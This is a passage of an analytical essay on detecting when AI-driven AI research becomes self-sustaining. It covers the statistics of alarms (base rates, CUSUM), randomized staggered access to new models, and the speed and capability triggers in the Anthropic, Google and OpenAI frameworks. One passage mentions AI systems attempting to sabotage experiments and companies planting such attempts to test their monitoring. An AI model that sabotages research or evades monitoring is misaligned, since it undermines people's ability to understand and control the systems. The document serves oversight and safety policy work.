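The corrections for chips so far assume that a given percentage increase in labour always raises research effort by the same percentage. If labour and computing power are complements, like left and right shoes, extra labour soon stops helping. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is low for complements. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, if both matter equally at the start.

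| Labour multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour can't more than double research effort, so Cotra's argument would have no solution for a speed-up of 2.5. The loop would also weaken as AI improved, since after a tenfold uplift a further 1 per cent increase in labour would add only 0.09 per cent to research effort. Staff could therefore report rapidly growing uplifts while the loop gain fell.

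Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies responded to changes in wages and the price of computing power. In one version of their analysis, researchers and computing power were easy to substitute for each other. In the other, where they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the two were strong complements. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The method also depends on companies choosing the most efficient mix of staff and chips, which is doubtful because they struggle to hire researchers and buy chips fast enough.

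Researchers tend to think chips are the constraint. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main limit on faster progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more thinking would not speed up research much. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing power on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments.

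Extra labour may still be useful when the queue is long, because better researchers could choose more informative experiments, stop failed ones earlier or learn the same thing from smaller models. METR's finding that Anthropic faced no obvious bottleneck over the next year also counts against strong complements, but Anthropic redacted the reasons.

### Giving some teams the better model first

A company could measure the speedup directly by randomly giving some research teams a new model while others keep the old one. If every team had the same chips, the difference in their results would reflect any limit that computing power imposes. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate over a software intelligence explosion needs experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues list results from a trial of extra capability among the data they most want.

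The trial would need a large step between models. Suppose the new model is 5 points better. It would raise research output 2.2-fold if the gain per point were at the threshold, and 1.5-fold if the gain were 9 per cent per point. If one team's output typically differs from another's by a factor of 1.6 for unrelated reasons, a company would need about 70 teams in each group to tell these cases apart, with each true value two standard errors from the dividing line. It would need nearly 1,800 teams in each group for a one-point step, such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

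Teams would also affect one another. Teams with the old model would benefit from tools built by teams with the new one, which would make the new model's effect look too small. If the teams share chips and those with the new model run more experiments, the others would wait longer for chips, which would make the effect look too large. Some teams might also postpone difficult work until they get the new model, as METR's developers did with their tasks.

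To learn whether chips are the constraint, the company could vary them as well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental computing power, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. The company could even more cheaply ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doubling is too small a change, because with elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2, doubling labour alone would raise research effort 1.33-, 1.41- and 1.46-fold, and no manager can judge that finely. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate the answers much better, but managers would have to imagine something further from their experience.

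A new waiting period at Anthropic is a possible starting point for such a trial. In November 2026, the company's chief executive proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026) quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers it hopelessly inadequate.

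The wait lengthens the generation time but does not change the threshold. If the generation time is half a year, a 14-day wait adds 8 per cent. A loop with a reproduction number of 1.5 would then double its improvements per cycle in about 11 months instead of 10. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic also wants a legal limit of 60 to 90 days. At 90 days, the doubling time would be about 15 months. These figures assume that the whole wait adds to the cycle, but in practice researchers can keep working with the previous model.

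An observer could learn little from the 14-day wait about how much the model speeds research, because every capabilities team gets the model at the same time. Any change after day 14 could have another cause, such as new chips or the end of a big project. Anthropic could help rule out other causes by giving the model to a random half of the teams on day 14 and to the rest later. A gap of 60 or 90 days between the two groups would be far more informative than a gap of two weeks, because most research takes longer than two weeks to produce results.

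Outsiders would also need a verifiable start date for each model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each model's weights with an auditor, then wait at least 10 days, and eventually perhaps 90, before using the model for anything except safety testing. The filings would provide that date. A company with 24 comparable teams could then repeat the random staggering with each new model and, if the steps were about 5 points each, have roughly the required 70 results per group after six releases. The response may well change over those releases, so it would be worth publishing each one's result separately.

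## When to sound an alarm

Even a well-run trial would give a company only an estimate with a margin of error, so someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. That decision depends partly on things the trial can't measure, such as how likely it was beforehand that the loop had become self-sustaining, and how much harm a false alarm or a missed detection would do.

### How often an alarm is right

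Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of real crossings and has a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. If 50 of 1,000 research loops have crossed the threshold, the test flags 40 of them, but it also flags 95 of the 950 that haven't. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30 per cent.

The base rate is the share of loops that were already self-sustaining before the test, here 5 per cent. It affects the result as much as the quality of the test does.

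| Chance of a crossing before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

No one knows the base rate at which AI research loops become self-sustaining, because there is no agreed case of one that has. Two people who assume different base rates can therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about whether a loop has become self-sustaining. For Anthropic in late 2026, a base rate of 5 per cent is probably too low, given METR's estimate that progress there has doubled.

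An alarm from a weak test barely changes the odds. For example, one from the most consistent indicator in O'Brien and colleagues' monthly lake data would raise a 5 per cent chance to only 6 per cent.

### Testing every month

Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If an observer runs 24 independent monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. Monthly estimates usually share data, which lowers this figure, but it stays well above 5 per cent.

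The observer could make each test stricter. Keeping the risk of a false alarm over two years at 5 per cent requires a false alarm rate of about 0.2 per cent per test. But each monthly test would then have only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a crossing that the original test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

Testing each estimate separately also misses evidence, because six months of slightly high estimates in a row are suspicious even if none would trigger an alarm alone.

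### Adding up weak evidence

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, combines this evidence in a running score. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for monitoring the quality of factory output. To use it on a research loop, the observer chooses a reproduction number for the loop before a crossing, m₀, and one for after it, m₁. If n parents have X offspring in a cycle and offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the new score is

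S_new = max(0, S_old + X · ln(m₁/m₀) − n · (m₁ − m₀))

The amount added is the logarithm of the ratio of the count's probability after a crossing to its probability before. With m₀ at 0.95 and m₁ at 1.05, this is almost exactly a tenth of the number of offspring minus the number of parents. Twenty parents with 24 offspring add 0.4 to the score, and 20 parents with 17 offspring subtract 0.3. The score never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out a later rise. The observer sounds the alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit.

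A test that runs indefinitely will eventually give a false alarm, so the useful measure is the average time between false alarms. A standard approximation links it to the detection delay:

delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / information per cycle

The information per cycle is the average rise in the score after a crossing. Near the threshold, each Poisson parent contributes about (m₁ − m₀)²/2, which is 0.005 here, so 20 parents contribute 0.1 per cycle. If the observer accepts one false alarm per 100 cycles, the delay is ln(100)/0.1, or about 46 cycles.

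This assumes that the number of parents stays at 20. If each cycle's offspring become the next cycle's parents, the number of parents and the information both grow by 5 per cent per cycle after the crossing. The delay is then about 25 cycles, during which activity more than triples.

The approximation overestimates how often false alarms occur when the limit is this low. It sets the limit at ln(100), or 4.6, which would put false alarms more than 1,000 cycles apart. With a finer approximation, the observer can lower the limit until false alarms come once per 100 cycles.

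| | Delay in cycles | With daily cycles | With half-yearly cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, constant counts | 46 | 6.5 weeks | 23 years |
| Simple formula, counts growing by 5% | 25 | 3.5 weeks | 12.5 years |
| Lower limit, constant counts | 17 | 2.5 weeks | 8.5 years |
| Lower limit, counts growing by 5% | 12 | under 2 weeks | 6 years |

The observer could shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. A limit of one per 100 half-yearly cycles, or one every 50 years, is stricter than most companies need. Allowing one every ten years would cut the delay from 17 cycles to about seven, or three and a half years. A better statistical method wouldn't help much, because when the two reproduction numbers are known and the data are independent, no other test with the same time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

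More data would shorten the delay most. A laboratory that logged 2,000 improvements per cycle would detect this crossing as soon as one cycle's offspring had arrived. If offspring numbers were as uneven as in SARS, the laboratory would need three or four cycles. A bigger change is also easier to detect. With only 20 parents per cycle, the simple formula gives a delay of about three cycles for a jump from 0.8 to 1.2.

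In practice, the reproduction number may pass 1 gradually. The score then tends to rise only after the crossing, and slowly. If the reproduction number rises by 0.01 per cycle and the number of parents stays at 20, the score takes about 21 cycles to reach 4.6. By then the reproduction number is already 1.2.

CUSUM also adds up errors in the record. If AI systems split the same work into 10 per cent more pieces each cycle, a reproduction number of 0.95 is measured as 1.045, and CUSUM raises a false alarm almost as quickly as it would raise a real one.

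### What the companies' rules test

The leading companies have written rules about automated research, but none of them uses the reproduction number.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's two triggers. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

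Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar pair of levels. Google reaches the first when its use of AI has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though the framework gives no figure for this. Google reaches the second when AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The framework recommends stronger protection against theft of the model at each level.

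OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of self-improvement capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps researchers, compared with their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it sustains, for several months, a pace at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI won't deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the basis of its approach.

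| Company | Trigger based on speed | Trigger based on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | AI can replace all research staff |
| Google | Progress is substantially faster than in the past | AI can replace any capabilities team |
| OpenAI | Progress is five times as fast for several months | AI is like a strong assistant (High) or a superhuman scientist (Critical) |

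A subcritical loop can set off any of the speed triggers. If all progress came from better algorithms, a loop gain of 0.5 would double the steady pace, and a gain of 0.8 would make it five times as fast. A supercritical loop can also stay below the triggers for a while. Under the earlier formula for growth that hasn't settled, a gain of 1.2 would have made progress only 1.7 times as fast by the time the contribution of outside input had grown by half, perhaps six months after the feedback began.

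Anthropic's requirement that acceleration seem likely to continue is the closest to a test of whether the loop is self-sustaining. But it doesn't control for changes in the number of people and chips. A subcritical loop could also meet it while its pace was still rising towards a steady level.

There are still good reasons to base an alarm on the speed of progress rather than the reproduction number. Fast progress leaves governments and safety researchers less time to respond, whatever the cause. In Forethought's subcritical example, software still improved about 30-fold in a year, while Burtsev's weakly supercritical loop crossed the threshold with almost no visible effect. Speed is also easier to measure. Capability triggers have a separate justification, since someone who stole a model that could automate research might use it to build much more dangerous ones.

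The reproduction number matters more when a company or government chooses a response. A cap on staff and chips would eventually slow the loop only if it were subcritical, so a government relying on a cap would need to know whether it was.

Google carries out its full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but a research loop closes when the company's own staff start using the model, which can happen earlier. The framework partly allows for this by letting Google use evidence about how fast its own research is accelerating. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels, which should leave a safety buffer until the next assessment.

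The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never specifies how to distinguish a superhuman research scientist from a system that is superhuman at narrow tasks. It adds that for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators. The speed trigger is more precise, but in the several months it takes to confirm a fivefold speed-up, AI would make as much progress as it previously made in more than a year.

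### A factor just below two

Anthropic's trigger shows that even a numerical rule is hard to apply. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, partly because its own tests had found that the model couldn't do research in key fields, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

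By August the question was whether the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it in July. In November, Cotra concluded from METR's wider assessment that the threshold had by then been crossed.

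Such disagreement is unsurprising when the measurements are so noisy. With errors as large as those in METR's main analysis, an estimated speed-up would have to be above about 2.6 times to show with 95 per cent confidence that progress had more than doubled, and below about 1.5 times to show that it hadn't. For estimates in between, the decision to sound an alarm depends on which side has the burden of proof.

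Companies can require proof that a model is safe, and sound an alarm when they don't have it. When tests suggested that a model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" such capabilities. This rule produces more false alarms and fewer misses than one that requires proof of danger.

Anthropic's policy lets it act on a doubling that it either observes or expects. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion covered only that model.

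Acting on forecasts shortens the detection delay, which is a problem even for a company with full access to its own records. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some of the evidence, including predictions of how future models will score, and Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

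### Indicators without trigger values

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Six of them bear most directly on the research loop.

| Indicator | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast efficiency is improving | Better algorithms, better data and larger training runs are hard to separate |
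| Staff surveys | Research uplift by type of task | People misjudge their gains and may leave out tasks they no longer do |
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Time use also changes with company priorities |
| Number of researchers | Human input to the loop | Staff numbers may stay high until automation is complete |
| Uses of computing power | A shift towards running AI inside the company | Companies need a system for classifying each use |
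| Computing power's share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing staff | The share also rises if a company simply buys more chips |

None of them measures the reproduction number, but together they cover much of what an observer needs to check whether efficiency is rising faster than staff and chips can explain. Chan and colleagues think companies could track staff numbers, computing power and spending fairly easily. Monitoring how researchers spend their time would require new software and raise privacy concerns.

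Most of the other indicators concern oversight, or whether people still understand the research process and can control it. For example, a company could record how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments, or plant such attempts and count how many its monitoring catches. These figures can help estimate how much damage a missed crossing might cause, though they don't help detect one. Missing a crossing would be especially dangerous if AI systems were making more of the important decisions while a growing share of their work had defects.

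Companies may not want to publish some of these figures. Chan and colleagues suggest giving governments confidential figures, perhaps as industry totals, on computing power, spending, AI's part in major decisions and attempts at sabotage.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify what value of any indicator should prompt action. Treating each indicator as a separate alarm would produce too many false alarms. If 14 independent indicators each had a 5 per cent false alarm rate, there would be a 51 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at every review. A company could avoid this by choosing an acceptable time between false alarms for the whole set, then setting each indicator's trigger value to achieve it.

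### What each mistake costs

When to sound an alarm depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example of 1,000 loops, acting on all 135 alarms means 95 needless interventions, and ignoring them means 40 misses. Acting is therefore worthwhile if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The test raises no alarm for the other 865 loops, but ten of them have become self-sustaining. Intervening in all 865 as well is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 86 times as bad as a false alarm.

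This test affects the decision only if a miss is between 2.4 and 86 times as bad as a false alarm. Whatever the test shows, the company should never intervene below that range and always intervene above it. With the lake indicator's error rates, the range shrinks to between 16 and 25, so a method that weak is rarely worth using, even for someone who worries a great deal about misses.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Keeping fuller records or inviting an outside evaluator does little harm, so weak evidence is enough to justify either step. Anthropic's plans for when it reaches its threshold include recording critical development activity and using AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems. The company has also made stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

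A false alarm does more harm if it stops work. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A needless delay of that length would postpone benefits such as faster medical research and might let less careful competitors catch up, but the company could resume training afterwards. The harm from missing a self-sustaining loop may be harder to reverse, especially if the miss allows someone to steal a model that can speed up research or leaves people unable to understand the systems they are supposed to control.

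Preparation also takes time. If better security takes six months to install and the pace of progress has doubled, the company will make as much progress in those six months as it used to make in a year. The alarm should therefore sound before the dangerous level is reached, which is the purpose of Google's safety buffer.

Frequent false alarms could make companies less willing to respond. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a company whose model technically crosses a threshold without seeming dangerous to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Google's framework explicitly permits a mild version of this, since the response to an alert may include changing the alert threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the threshold was badly placed, but a company under commercial pressure could also change a well-placed threshold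 to avoid responding.

A two-stage alarm would reduce this problem. Weak evidence would trigger a minor response and a second test, and only a second alarm would trigger a major response. Two independent alarms, each with the 80 per cent detection rate and 10 per cent false alarm rate used earlier, would raise the probability of a crossing from 5 per cent to 77 per cent. The second test has to use different evidence, because a surge in hiring that distorted one analysis of capability scores would probably distort another. Freezing one team's staff and chips would be a better check, if the loop was slow enough to allow it.
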